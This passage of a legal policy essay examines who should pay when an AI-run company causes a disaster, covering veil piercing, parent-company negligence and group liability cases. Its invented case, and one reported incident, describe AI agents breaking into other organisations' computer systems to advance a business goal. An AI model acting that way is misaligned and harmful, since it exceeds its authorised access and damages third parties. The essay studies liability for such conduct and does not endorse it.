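# Making owners pay for disasters caused by AI-run companies: joint and several liability and compliance safe harbours

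## Who can be sued when an AI causes a disaster

When an AI causes a disaster, the victims cannot sue the AI itself under present law, so they have to find a person or company that is legally responsible for it. If the AI makes all of a company's decisions, they can sue that company, but it may own too little to pay them, and its owners are not normally liable for its debts. One proposal would make the people and firms that own or control the AI liable for the whole loss, with some protection for those that had met safety requirements beforehand.

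Victims would usually sue in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. For example, a lorry driver who looks at a phone and hits a shop front commits the tort of negligence, and the shopkeeper can sue for the cost of repair whether or not the police bring a criminal case. To win, the shopkeeper must show that the driver had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and therefore caused damage of a foreseeable kind. Under strict liability, which in many countries covers defective products, the victim need not prove carelessness. A catastrophic tort is one whose damage exceeds everything the wrongdoer owns, so the victim can win the case and still go largely unpaid.

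### Why a company can be a defendant and an AI cannot

Only a legal person can be sued. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that commonly includes owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have legal personality, and some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. No AI system has it, and the Law Commission concludes that a claimant must look for a human or a company to hold accountable.

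The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law in technology, took the same line in a legal statement of July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) deals with unintended harm. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it reasons that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies who develop, deploy and use it. The statement does not bind any court. *AI and liability* (2026), a note on the January draft by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, warned that significant questions will remain until English judges rule on particular cases.

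Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its new definition of "person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", as recorded in FastDemocracy's legislative tracker entry *HB 849* (2025). Legislators are mostly worried about who gets blamed. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill, which passed that state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

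California's Assembly Bill 316 is narrower. It prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology, but it leaves other defences in place. The Indian Express noted in August 2026 that a defendant can still argue that its own conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the responsibility.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that an AI would need legal capacity, an estate (property of its own) and a human to represent it before it could be liable for its own torts. A language model has no property, so a claimant could not collect damages from it even if a court ordered it to pay. An ordinary company already meets all three requirements. A claimant can sue it by name, a court can seize its property, and its directors can speak for it. English law also requires a company to register, to name its directors and the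 people with significant control over it, and to file annual accounts.

The Law Commission considered giving some AI systems legal personality but made no proposal. Legal personality might fill gaps in which nobody is responsible for a harm. It might also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, but the main objection is that developers could then use such systems as "liability shields". An AI-run company raises the same objection under existing law, because the company is already a legal person and its owners are already protected from its debts.

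### An AI as a tool, and a company run by AI

Debate about AI liability often mixes these two situations, and the victim's problem is different in each.

Herbosch observes that current law treats AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision, as tools, much like older software. If a shipping line uses an agent to book berths and the agent damages a port's computers, the port's claim is therefore against whoever made or used the agent. The鈥痜irm that trained the model is the developer. The shipping line is the deployer, the person or firm that put the AI to work.

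The port may struggle to work out which of them that is. The Law Commission sets out seven steps between collecting training data and monitoring the finished system, and a separate firm may perform each one. In its example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider controls how the system is used but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the data may have shaped the system but has no contact with the patient. If everyone in the chain took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is liable, which lawyers call a liability gap. The size of this gap is disputed. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless such acts were unforeseeable.

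An AI-run company (or AI subsidiary) is a legal entity that people or firms own but AI systems manage. People have already proposed such companies. Suppose the agent that damages the port is managing a small AI-run freight company. The company is the obvious defendant, but it may have almost no money. Better rules on which firm in the supply chain owed a duty of care would solve this problem only if they let the port sue someone richer.

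Laws that deny personhood to AI do little about AI-run companies. Tennessee's definition stops a machine from being a person, but a company managed by machines is still a legal person. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further and would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. The bill was still pending in June 2026, when The Regulatory Review surveyed the field. Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as he put it in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

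The bill probably would not achieve this for an AI-run company. A company with a human director who signs whatever the AI decides would seem to comply with the ban on appointments. The main liability clause makes the "owner or user" of the AI liable for harm, and the bill defines an owner as any person or corporation that creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. The AI-run company fits that definition, so a port suing under the clause might recover only from that company, which has little money. To make a parent company pay the AI-run company's debts, the port would have to rely on a separate provision, which requires further proof, such as evidence that the subsidiary was deliberately underfunded.

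It is also unclear how an AI-run company can commit a tort. Most companies pay for accidents through vicarious liability, which makes them liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, without being at fault themselves. A haulage firm, for example, pays when its driver is careless. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce's position is that an AI cannot owe duties, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as such. A company with no employees would then have to be at fault itself, for instance because it ran its business on an untested system. How a judge would find such fault in a company where no human makes decisions is an open question. The invented case below assumes that the court found it.

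### Five terms

All the examples use the same accident. Two builders, A and B, carelessly start a fire that does $100,000 of damage to a neighbour's house, and a court puts 70% of the fault on A and 30% on B.

- *Joint and several liability:* each defendant owes the victim the whole loss, whatever its own share of fault. The neighbour can collect all $100,000 from B.
- *Several liability:* each defendant owes only its own share. The neighbour can collect no more than $30,000 from B.
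- *Contribution:* a defendant who paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others. Having paid the full $100,000, B can claim $70,000 back from A.
- *Judgment-proof:* unable to pay the damages a court awards. A has no savings and no insurance, so B's claim for $70,000 is worth nothing.
- *Limited liability:* the owners of a company lose at most what they invested in it. If A is a company that C set up with $5,000, C loses the $5,000 and keeps everything else.

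If A and B can both pay, the neighbour receives $100,000 under either rule. If A cannot pay its $70,000 share, the neighbour bears that loss under several liability. Under joint and several liability, B must pay it on top of its own $30,000, even though B was less at fault than A.

Limited liability affects people who chose to deal with the company differently from those who did not. A bank that lends to A can first ask C for a personal guarantee, but the neighbour never had the chance to bargain. Limited liability also does not protect owners who do wrong themselves. If C had personally told the builders to leave a blowlamp burning, C would owe damages whatever happened to the company.

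### An invented case

The following case and its figures are fictional. An AI-run freight company has $20 million in assets. To speed up its shipments, the AI breaks into a port's control systems, causing $2 billion in property damage. (In a real break-in in July 2026, AI agents from the developer OpenAI got into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face.) The port, which stands here for everyone who lost property, sues four defendants, and the court divides the fault among them.

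| Defendant | Share of fault | That share of the $2 billion | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI-run freight company | 60% | $1.2 billion | $20 million |
| Its sole owner | 15% | $300 million | $600 million |
| The developer of the AI model | 15% | $300 million | $50 billion |
| The hosting firm, whose servers run the AI | 10% | $200 million | $80 million |

The assets are what a court could reach, not counting insurance. If the port can collect only from the freight company, it recovers $20 million of its $2 billion loss, or 1%.

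The owner's 15% share, $300 million, is for its own carelessness, such as setting no limits on how the AI could deal with ports, so limited liability does not protect the owner from it. Limited liability does protect the owner from the company's $1.2 billion share, and the central dispute is whether it should continue to do so. Even taking everything the owner has would not fully compensate the port. The owner and the company together hold $620 million, or 31% of the loss, and the hosting firm's assets bring the total to $700 million, or 35%. Without insurance or some other fund, the remaining $1.3 billion can come only from the developer, which bears 15% of the fault. A drafter therefore has to justify either making the developer pay that much or leaving the port to bear the loss.

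The company's small assets also weaken its incentive to avoid causing harm. If the break-in has a 1% chance of causing the $2 billion of damage, the expected cost to the port is $20 million. But the company can't lose more than the $20 million it owns, so its expected cost is only $200,000. If faster shipments earn it more than that, it can expect to profit from breaking in. An AI managing the company purely for profit would therefore have a reason to do it, as would a human manager with the same instructions.

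### What a drafter has to decide

Courts sometimes make an owner pay for its company's wrongs, and some statutes treat a group of related companies as one debtor for a given harm. A drafter needs to know how far these existing rules would help the port before writing a new one.

If they fall short, the drafter must decide who counts as a principal, meaning a person or firm that owns, controls or directs an AI and may have to answer for what it does. The freight company's sole owner is the easy candidate. The developer and the hosting firm are harder to decide on, and the developer has nearly all the money. The drafter must then decide whether the port has to prove that each principal was careless or only that the AI did the damage. Finally, the drafter has to divide the debt, by joint and several liability, several liability or something in between, and settle who can claim contribution from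 whom.

None of that helps the port if the defendants it can reach cannot pay a judgment, so the rule also needs a source of money, such as compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital. Only then can the drafter sensibly set the terms of a safe harbour, which fully or partly protects a party from liability if it met stated requirements. The drafter has to decide whether a developer that passed every required safety test should owe the port less than $2 billion or nothing, and what the developer must show about how it built the AI and what it did afterwards to earn the reduction.

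## When courts make an owner pay for its company's wrongs

If the legislature does nothing, the port in the invented case has two ways to seek payment from the freight company's owner. It can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means making the owner pay the company's debts despite limited liability. Or it can sue the owner for the owner's own carelessness, and limited liability is no defence to that claim. The port would probably try both, because they depend on different facts.

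### Veil piercing

The classic American case is *Berkey v. Third Avenue Railway* (1926). Minnie Berkey was injured in an accident on a New York tram line run by a small company, and she sued its parent (a company that owns another, its subsidiary). The parent, the Third Avenue Railway, owned nearly all of the small company's shares, and the two companies had nearly the same directors and executives. New York's highest court nevertheless ruled against her. Judge Benjamin Cardozo explained that a parent must pay when its "dominion" is so complete that the subsidiary is really acting on its behalf. If its control is weaker, judges fall back on "the tests of honesty and justice", and can ignore the separation between the companies where respecting it would defeat some public policy. In Berkey's case, policy favoured keeping the companies separate, because New York did not let one tram company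 run another's route without official approval, and Cardozo thought that treating the two as one would undermine that rule.

Many American courts now make an owner pay only if the owner and the company had no real separation and respecting the company's separate existence would lead to fraud or injustice. Judges consider whether the owner mixed its money with the company's, whether anyone kept proper records, and whether the company had enough capital. They weigh these facts together, so lawyers find the outcome hard to predict.

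Thin capital was the main issue in a taxi case forty years later. According to Judge Keating's dissent in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Carlton had organised ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance that New York required. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, a law-review note on the case, reports that the minimum was $10,000 and that the cabs were heavily mortgaged. One of the cabs hit Walkovszky, and he sued Carlton personally because his injuries cost more than the cab's company could pay.

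The majority rejected Walkovszky's complaint as drafted. Carlton had bought the insurance the law required, and if $10,000 was too little, the legislature could raise the minimum. To hold Carlton personally liable, Walkovszky had to claim that Carlton was running the business as his own, for example by taking the companies' money whenever he liked. The courts later let Walkovszky proceed with an amended complaint. Keating would have let the original complaint proceed, because he thought Carlton had deliberately underfunded the companies from the start to avoid paying for accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to cause.

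English judges are more reluctant to make an owner pay. Cape Industries headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through a subsidiary. Workers who fell ill at a Texas factory won a judgment against Cape in an American court. To enforce it in England, they had to show that Cape itself had been present in the United States. In *Adams v Cape* (1989) the Court of Appeal refused to treat the group as a single business. It also found that the American subsidiary was neither a sham nor Cape's representative. The workers' lawyer objected that Cape had arranged its companies to profit from the American trade without the risk of being sued over it. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that the right to arrange a group this way was "inherent in our corporate law".

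The UK Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine further in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013). Lord Sumption limited piercing to cases where someone already has a legal obligation and uses a company to evade it. The port had no claim against anyone when the owner set up the freight company, so an English court would almost certainly refuse to pierce the veil.

### How often courts pierce

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, analysed 1,583 American decisions reported up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40% of them. Tort victims succeeded less often than people with contracts, although most commentators had expected the opposite because tort victims never chose to deal with the company.

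*If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) applied his method to a sample of later cases and pooled the results with two earlier recounts. It found that courts had become less willing to pierce the corporate veil and that tort victims still did worse.

| Share of cases in which the court pierced | Thompson, up to 1985 | *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, 1986–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40% of 1,583 | 32.5% of 662 |
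| Contract claims | 42% of 779 | 31% of 308 |
| Tort claims | 31% of 226 | 21% of 100 |
| Owner is one individual | 50% of 276 | 39% of 199 |
| Owner is a parent company | 37% of 386 | 20% of 142 |
| Company is publicly traded | 0 of 9 | 0 of 13 |

Part of the gap between tort and contract may come from the kinds of cases in each group. About two-thirds of Thompson's tort cases were against corporate owners, who lose less often than individual owners. Contract cases more often involve an owner who misled a creditor, although the gap remained when Thompson excluded those cases.

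In 2010, Peter Oh disputed that this gap exists. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* reports that when he separated fraud claims from the contract and tort cases, tort claims succeeded slightly more often than contract claims. Over the years that Thompson and the earlier recounts had covered, he found that courts pierced the veil in about 53% of tort cases and 46% of contract cases.

None of these percentages is the port's chance of winning. They leave out the cases that settled, and an owner with bad facts has good reason to settle. The result for public companies is firmer. In neither count did the shareholders of a publicly traded company have to pay its debts. (A publicly traded parent can still have to pay for its subsidiary.)

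Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, looked only at cases in which the court had pierced the veil, using over 300 decisions from almost four years. He concluded that in about three-quarters of them the judge could rationally have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. The port lent the freight company nothing and relied on no promise from it, so arguing deception is unlikely to help. The port would do better to look for evidence that the owner improperly took money out of the company.

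### Piercing the freight company's veil

The port's lawyers would probably start with domination. Thompson's category for this factor included cases where the owner paid the company's expenses or treated it as one of its own departments, and cases where the company took no independent action. Courts pierced the corporate veil in 57% of the cases where they found domination, and in 73% in the later count.

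An owner that left all decisions to an AI does not fit this description well. The owner never told the company which ships to send or how to deal with the port. It looks more like a passive investor, and in five of the six cases where Thompson found a passive shareholder, the court refused to pierce the corporate veil.

The port could reply that the company had no mind of its own, because the owner approved the AI, could replace it at any time, and employed no human manager who might have refused the plan. This argument is reasonable, but every sole owner can replace a company's directors, and American courts have long held that owning all the shares does not by itself make the owner liable. The port would have a stronger case if it found instructions from the owner that made the AI put the owner's profits ahead of the company's solvency, because the owner would then have controlled the company's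 decisions in advance, even though it made none of them on the day.

Poor record-keeping would be even harder to prove. Small businesses often forget to hold meetings or keep minutes, and courts treat this as a sign that the company was never really separate from its owner, but an AI can produce the minutes and keep separate accounts at almost no cost.

Thin capital looks more promising, since the company had $20 million and caused $2 billion of damage. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* reports that in cases after 1985 where courts found too little capital, they pierced the veil 88% of the time. But this doesn't show that thin capital caused the result, because a judge who has already decided to pierce has a reason to mention it. In Thompson's count, only 12 tort cases mentioned thin capital, and courts pierced in nine of them.

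A common formula calls for enough capital to cover the liabilities that the business could expect. For a small freight firm, $20 million may well be enough to cover damaged cargo and the occasional collision, so the port would have to show that the owner should have expected an AI with these abilities and instructions to break into someone's computers. *Walkovszky* would help the owner if it had bought all the insurance the law required, even if the law required very little.

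The port's best evidence might be in the bank records. An AI told to maximise the owner's return could send all spare cash to the owner every night, leaving the company just enough to operate. If the owner knew of these transfers and kept the money, the port could argue that the owner had stripped the company of its assets, which is one of the two kinds of misconduct that Gevurtz looked for.

Even if the port won, the owner's assets would limit what it could collect. Under several liability, piercing would add the company's $1.2 billion share to the owner's $300 million, so the owner would owe $1.5 billion. But the owner has only $600 million, so piercing would bring the port an extra $300 million, or 15% of its loss.

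### When the owner is itself at fault

The US Supreme Court considered a parent company's own liability for pollution in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), under a federal statute that makes anyone who operates a polluting site pay to clean it up. CPC had set up a subsidiary to run a chemical plant in Michigan, which badly contaminated the soil and groundwater. The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator, largely because it owned the subsidiary and had filled the subsidiary's board and senior posts with CPC people.

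The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was the wrong test. Justice Souter wrote in the opinion, published by FindLaw, that a court must look at the parent's dealings with the plant itself. CPC would be an operator if it had managed or directed work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. If it had only controlled the subsidiary, the government would have to pierce the corporate veil to hold it liable.

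The two companies shared several executives, so the Court also had to decide whom they were acting for. Courts generally presume that such people wear their "subsidiary hats" when they do the subsidiary's business. *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) lists exceptions, including "an agent of the parent with no hat to wear but the parent's hat". An environmental official at CPC held no post at the subsidiary but played a prominent part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether he had gone beyond a parent's normal oversight. The ruling gave parents a reason to stay out of handling their subsidiaries' waste, and economists later found that subsidiaries' plants polluted more after it.

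*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it would not directly govern the port's claim, but a judge could borrow its distinction between running a company and running the system that did the damage. If the owner held the licence for the AI, ran it from its own account and lent its services to the freight company, the port could argue that the owner operated the system that broke in. If the freight company held the licence and the account, the owner could argue that it was only a shareholder, so a careful lawyer would arrange things this way in advance. The presumption about which hat a shared manager is wearing may not work at all if the same AI manages both businesses, because there may be no record of which one it was acting for when it attacked the port.

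English courts use the ordinary law of negligence to hold careless parent companies liable. David Chandler worked for a subsidiary of Cape, the defendant in *Adams*, for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. In 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and it had never had insurance that would cover him. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012) the Court of Appeal held Cape liable for its own failure to protect him.

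Lady Justice Arden insisted that she was not piercing the veil. Cape had employed a scientist and a doctor to look after health and safety across the group, knew how dangerous asbestos was, and knew what conditions were like at Chandler's factory. She described one situation in which a parent owes a duty to its subsidiary's workers. In that situation, the two companies are in the same line of business, and the parent knows or should know more about the relevant safety risks. It also knows or should know that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe, and should foresee that the subsidiary or its workers will rely on it for protection.

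The port is an outsider to the freight company, so Arden's point about workers relying on the parent does not easily apply to it. Two later Supreme Court cases extended the reasoning to outsiders. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and its British parent, Vedanta, saying that the mine had poisoned their water. Lord Briggs held that parent companies need no special test, and that Vedanta's duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the operations that caused the harm. He added that a parent could owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but failed to do so.

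*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) involved more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta who blamed oil spills on Shell's Nigerian subsidiary. The Court of Appeal had stopped their claim against the parent before trial, partly because it thought Shell did not control the subsidiary's operations closely enough. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Lord Hamblen explained that controlling a company is different from managing part of its business. A subsidiary can keep formal control of a pipeline while the parent's people manage it.

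These two cases give only limited support for extending parent liability to the owners of AI-run companies, because in both the court decided only that the claim against the parent was arguable enough to go to trial. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and the Shell claims were still awaiting a full trial when the High Court ruled on preliminary questions in June 2025. In *Chandler* the court did find the parent liable, but the case concerned one worker and a parent that knew exactly what the danger was.

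### An owner who stays away

In the invented case, the court blamed the owner for setting no limits on how the AI could deal with ports. The port might find it hard to establish liability on that basis in a real English court, because English law generally imposes no duty to stop someone else from causing damage.

One exception covers people who had control over whoever caused the harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because its officers were supposed to control the boys. Arden relied on this case in *Chandler*. The freight company's owner also could have restrained the AI but did not, so the port would argue that the same reasoning applies.

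The owner would rely on *Thompson v Renwick Group* (2014), in which the Court of Appeal held that a parent that did little more than hold shares owed no duty to a subsidiary's worker. The parent had appointed a director responsible for health and safety, but he did that job for the subsidiary. The owner would argue that the AI likewise worked for the freight company, in which the owner had merely invested. A court could choose either analogy, depending largely on whether the owner had picked the AI and written its instructions or had bought shares in a business that was already running.

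The choice affects owners' incentives. One owner's engineers might review the AI's plans every week and forbid it to touch other people's computers, but miss a loophole. Another owner might never look. Under *Vedanta*, the careful owner is more likely to owe a duty of care because it involved itself in the activity that caused the damage. It can still win by showing that its checks were reasonable, but that may take a long trial. The absent owner can try to have the claim thrown out at the start by arguing that it owed the port no duty.

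Critics of *Chandler* have made much the same complaint about ordinary corporate groups. If liability depends on how much control a parent exercised, a parent with sensible group-wide safety policies can be held liable while one that ignored its subsidiaries is not. *Vedanta* partly fixes this, since an owner that advertises close supervision of its AI cannot escape liability by failing to supervise it. But an owner that neither promises supervision nor provides it is still hard to hold liable. A legislature could remove this advantage by imposing the duty on any owner with the power to set its AI's limits, whether or not the owner uses that power.

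### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster shows what can happen to such claims when the damage is enormous. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, which was 50.9% owned by its American parent, Union Carbide Corporation.

India passed a law in 1985 that gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government sued the parent in New York, where it hoped for faster proceedings and larger damages. It argued mainly that a multinational is a single enterprise, so the parent should be liable for a dangerous plant anywhere in the group. It also alleged that the parent itself had been negligent, for instance in designing the plant. Some statutes make a whole group liable for certain harms, but the government had none to rely on.

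No American court decided whether the theory was right. In 1986 Judge John Keenan sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts. He reasoned that most of the witnesses and documents were in India, and that Indian engineers had done much of the detailed design and run the plant. The parent company had used the same facts to argue that it was not responsible for the disaster.

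The government sued again in Bhopal for $3.3 billion. In December 1987 the district court ordered the parent to pay about $270 million as an interim measure. The state's High Court cut this to about $190 million in April 1988, but it was willing to look behind the corporate veil and found a strong case that the parent had real control. Union Carbide appealed to India's Supreme Court. The two sides settled in February 1989 for $470 million, before any ruling on who was liable. The parent paid about $425 million and the Indian company paid the rest.

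The settlement was about 14% of the amount claimed. Indian authorities eventually made awards on more than 570,000 claims, so the settlement averaged roughly $820 per claim before interest. The government later asked for more money, but the Supreme Court rejected the request in 2023.

It is hard to say how much of the discount came from doubts about the parent's liability. The $3.3 billion was the government's own figure, and the government was in a weaker bargaining position because many victims needed money quickly. But more than four years after the leak, it still had to negotiate without knowing whether any court would finally hold the parent liable, and the port would face the same uncertainty.

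## Laws that make a whole group pay

Some legal systems have group liability, the kind of rule that the Indian government lacked in the Bhopal case. It treats related companies as one debtor for a given harm and, unlike veil piercing, does not require proof that the owner abused the company. Shipping law and Roman law also made owners liable for others' acts, but often capped that liability.

### Cartels: the owner has to disprove control

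EU competition law imposes fines on "undertakings", economic units that may consist of several companies. The leading case on parent companies is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Subsidiaries of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, had joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, held five companies in the group jointly and severally liable for a fine of €20.99 million. One of the five was the group's ultimate parent, which had taken no part in the cartel.

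The court upheld the fine. The Commission only has to prove that a parent owns all of a subsidiary. Judges then presume that the parent had "decisive influence" over the subsidiary, unless the parent shows that the subsidiary acted independently on the market. The parent can use any evidence about the economic, organisational and legal links between the two. The Commission defended putting this burden on the parent by pointing out that the group has all the information about how it works internally. The same is true of an AI-run company, since the owner can usually read the AI's instructions and logs and the port cannot.

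Akzo Nobel objected that the rule was so broad that it amounted to strict liability. The court disagreed, reasoning that the economic unit had broken the law and the parent was part of that unit. In practice, though, the parent pays without anyone proving that it did anything wrong.

Owners rarely rebut the presumption. It also covers parents that hold "almost all" of the shares, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Goldman Sachs, which controlled a cable maker through an investment fund, argued that it was only a financial investor. It held less than 100% of the shares for most of the relevant period but had all the votes, and in 2021 the court upheld its joint liability for a €37 million fine. A foundation called Portielje, which owned nearly all of a Belgian removals firm, pointed out that the firm had held no shareholders' meeting during the relevant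 period. A lower EU court accepted its defence in 2011, but the Court of Justice reversed the ruling in 2013. Some parents have done better by attacking the Commission's reasoning. The chemicals group Air Liquide won because the Commission had not explained why it rejected the group's evidence, as the law firm Soulier Avocats notes.

The European Commission fined the Schindler group, a Swiss lift maker, about €144 million for taking part in lift cartels. Schindler pointed to its compliance programme and argued that it had done what it could to stop its employees from breaking the law. The Court of Justice rejected this defence in 2013. The lower court had even treated the programme as a sign that the parent company supervised its subsidiaries.

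These cases concerned fines, which cannot exceed 10% of the undertaking's yearly turnover, but the port wants compensation, which has no such limit. In *Skanska* (2019) the Court of Justice held that the same concept of an undertaking determines who owes damages to a cartel's victims. In *Sumal* (2021) a Spanish company had bought two lorries from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler, the German parent company that the Commission had fined for a lorry cartel. The court held that a victim could sue the subsidiary for the parent's infringement if the victim proved that the two companies formed one economic unit and that the subsidiary's business was connected with the infringement, for instance because it sold the products the cartel covered. This helps a victim whose local courts can easily reach the subsidiary but not its foreign parent.

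If a legislature copied the *Akzo* rule for AI disasters, the freight company's sole owner would have to prove that it didn't control the company. It would argue that the company was independent because the AI made every decision without instructions. The *Goldman Sachs* and *Portielje* cases suggest that EU judges would be sceptical, since the owner could replace the AI at any time. But those cases are about companies run by humans, so a careful drafter would state that leaving decisions to an AI is not evidence of independence. Without that provision, owners who supervised the AI less would have a stronger defence.

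### The Fundão dam: everyone responsible for the activity

In November 2015 the Fundão dam in south-eastern Brazil collapsed, releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste and killing 19 people. Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned and ran the dam. Vale, a Brazilian mining firm, owned half of Samarco, and a subsidiary of the Anglo-Australian miner BHP owned the other half. More than 600,000 claimants sued BHP's parent companies in London, where one of those companies was listed on the stock exchange.

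Brazil's environmental statute makes polluters strictly liable, and defines a polluter as anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for an activity that degrades the environment. In November 2025, O'Farrell (2025) held in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* that BHP was a polluter. Both sides had accepted that Brazilian law applied. The law firm Sidley, in *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025), called the case the first in which a court had held a UK-based parent liable for an overseas subsidiary's actions.

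BHP argued that only Samarco, which operated the dam and held the licence, could be directly responsible, and that a company could be indirectly responsible only if it had breached a duty of safety. BHP's representatives had sat on Samarco's board and committees, but BHP described this as the ordinary use of a shareholder's power. The claimants asked the judge to weigh several factors together, such as BHP's control over Samarco, its part in decisions to expand the mine and raise the dam, its role in managing the risk of collapse, and the money it invested and earned.

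The judge preferred the claimants' approach. She found that BHP's team had taken part in everything from strategy to "detailed operational matters", and that BHP and Vale had in practice controlled and operated Samarco. BHP owned only half of Samarco, so a presumption based on full ownership would not have applied.

She also found BHP liable for its own negligence. Part of the dam had slipped in August 2014, and BHP's own expert agreed that this should have prompted an analysis of the dam's stability. The judge found that such an analysis would have shown by September 2014 that there was a serious risk of collapse. Samarco kept raising the dam. She rejected the claimants' argument that Brazilian company law makes a controlling shareholder owe a duty to the surrounding community, accepting the contrary evidence of BHP's experts.

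BHP's liability rested mostly on what it had done in running the mine, so an owner that stayed away from its AI-run company would argue that its own case was different. That argument might fail in Brazil, where the Superior Court of Justice, in an earlier environmental case, treated people who finance or profit from others' pollution like the polluters themselves. BHP argued that funding and profit alone were not enough, but the judge in BHP's case found the company so involved that her decision gives little guidance on a purely passive investor.

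In January 2026 the High Court refused BHP permission to appeal against the finding of liability. On 6 May 2026 Lord Justice Fraser (2026), in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, refused again, finding "ample evidence" for the trial judge's conclusions. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and appeal judges seldom disturb findings of fact. Because the finding of liability rests on foreign law, the case is also weak authority for anyone suing under English law. The law firm Linklaters, in *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*, stresses that the judgment does not reflect English principles on mass claims.

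No court has yet awarded damages. The claimants' lawyers had valued the case at up to £36 billion, according to the Straits Times report *BHP refused permission to appeal UK judgment over 2015 Brazil dam collapse*. BHP expects the final figure to be much lower. It says that about 40% of the individual claimants will drop out because they have already settled in Brazil, according to Agência Brasil's *Justiça inglesa nega novo recurso de mineradora sobre caso Mariana* (2026). The damages trial should start in April 2027 and will use 40 lead claimants, as the barristers' chambers Serle Court reported in *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation*. The claimants' solicitors, Pogust Goodhead, expect closing speeches in March 2028, more than 12 years after the collapse, according to their article *Court of Appeal shuts down BHP's attempt to overturn Mariana liability judgment*.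 Parreiras (2026) reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would consider whether a committee of clients could replace the firm as the representative of 442,000 claimants, in *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos*.

The two sides had together spent more than £300 million on the case by the end of the liability stage. A test that weighs many factors can cover owners that a share-ownership test would miss, but proving those factors took 50 days of trial hearings.

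### Germany: paying the controlled company

Under Germany's Stock Corporation Act of 1965, a parent company can sign a control agreement with a subsidiary that lets the parent issue binding orders, even ones that harm the subsidiary. In return, the parent must cover the subsidiary's annual losses while the agreement lasts. Many parents accept the same duty by signing a profit-transfer agreement, which a group needs in order to pool its profits and losses for tax.

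If the freight company had such an agreement with its owner, the damages it owed the port would count as a loss, and the owner would have to cover that loss. The owner could not escape this by showing that it had been careful or had known nothing about the break-in. But an owner that expects its company to cause disasters can decline to sign.

Without an agreement, a controlling owner that makes a stock corporation act against its own interests must compensate the company by the end of the financial year or pay damages. The owner can defend itself by showing that a prudent independent manager would have done the same. This rule mainly protects the company's assets, so outsiders usually benefit only indirectly. An owner that gave the AI no instructions would probably owe nothing, because the owner had not made the company do anything.

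German judges went further for private limited companies, then narrowed the liability. In the *Video* decision of 1991, the Federal Court of Justice came close to presuming that a sole owner who managed the company and had other businesses must cover its losses. Critics complained that this would end limited liability for many small firms. In 1993 the court required evidence that the owner had disregarded the company's interests. Since 2007 it has confined this liability to owners who deliberately strip a company of the assets it needs to pay its debts. The owner owes the money to the company rather than directly to its creditors. A legislature that wants to presume control should therefore write the presumption into the statute, along with the harms it covers.

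### Looking through companies for shareholders

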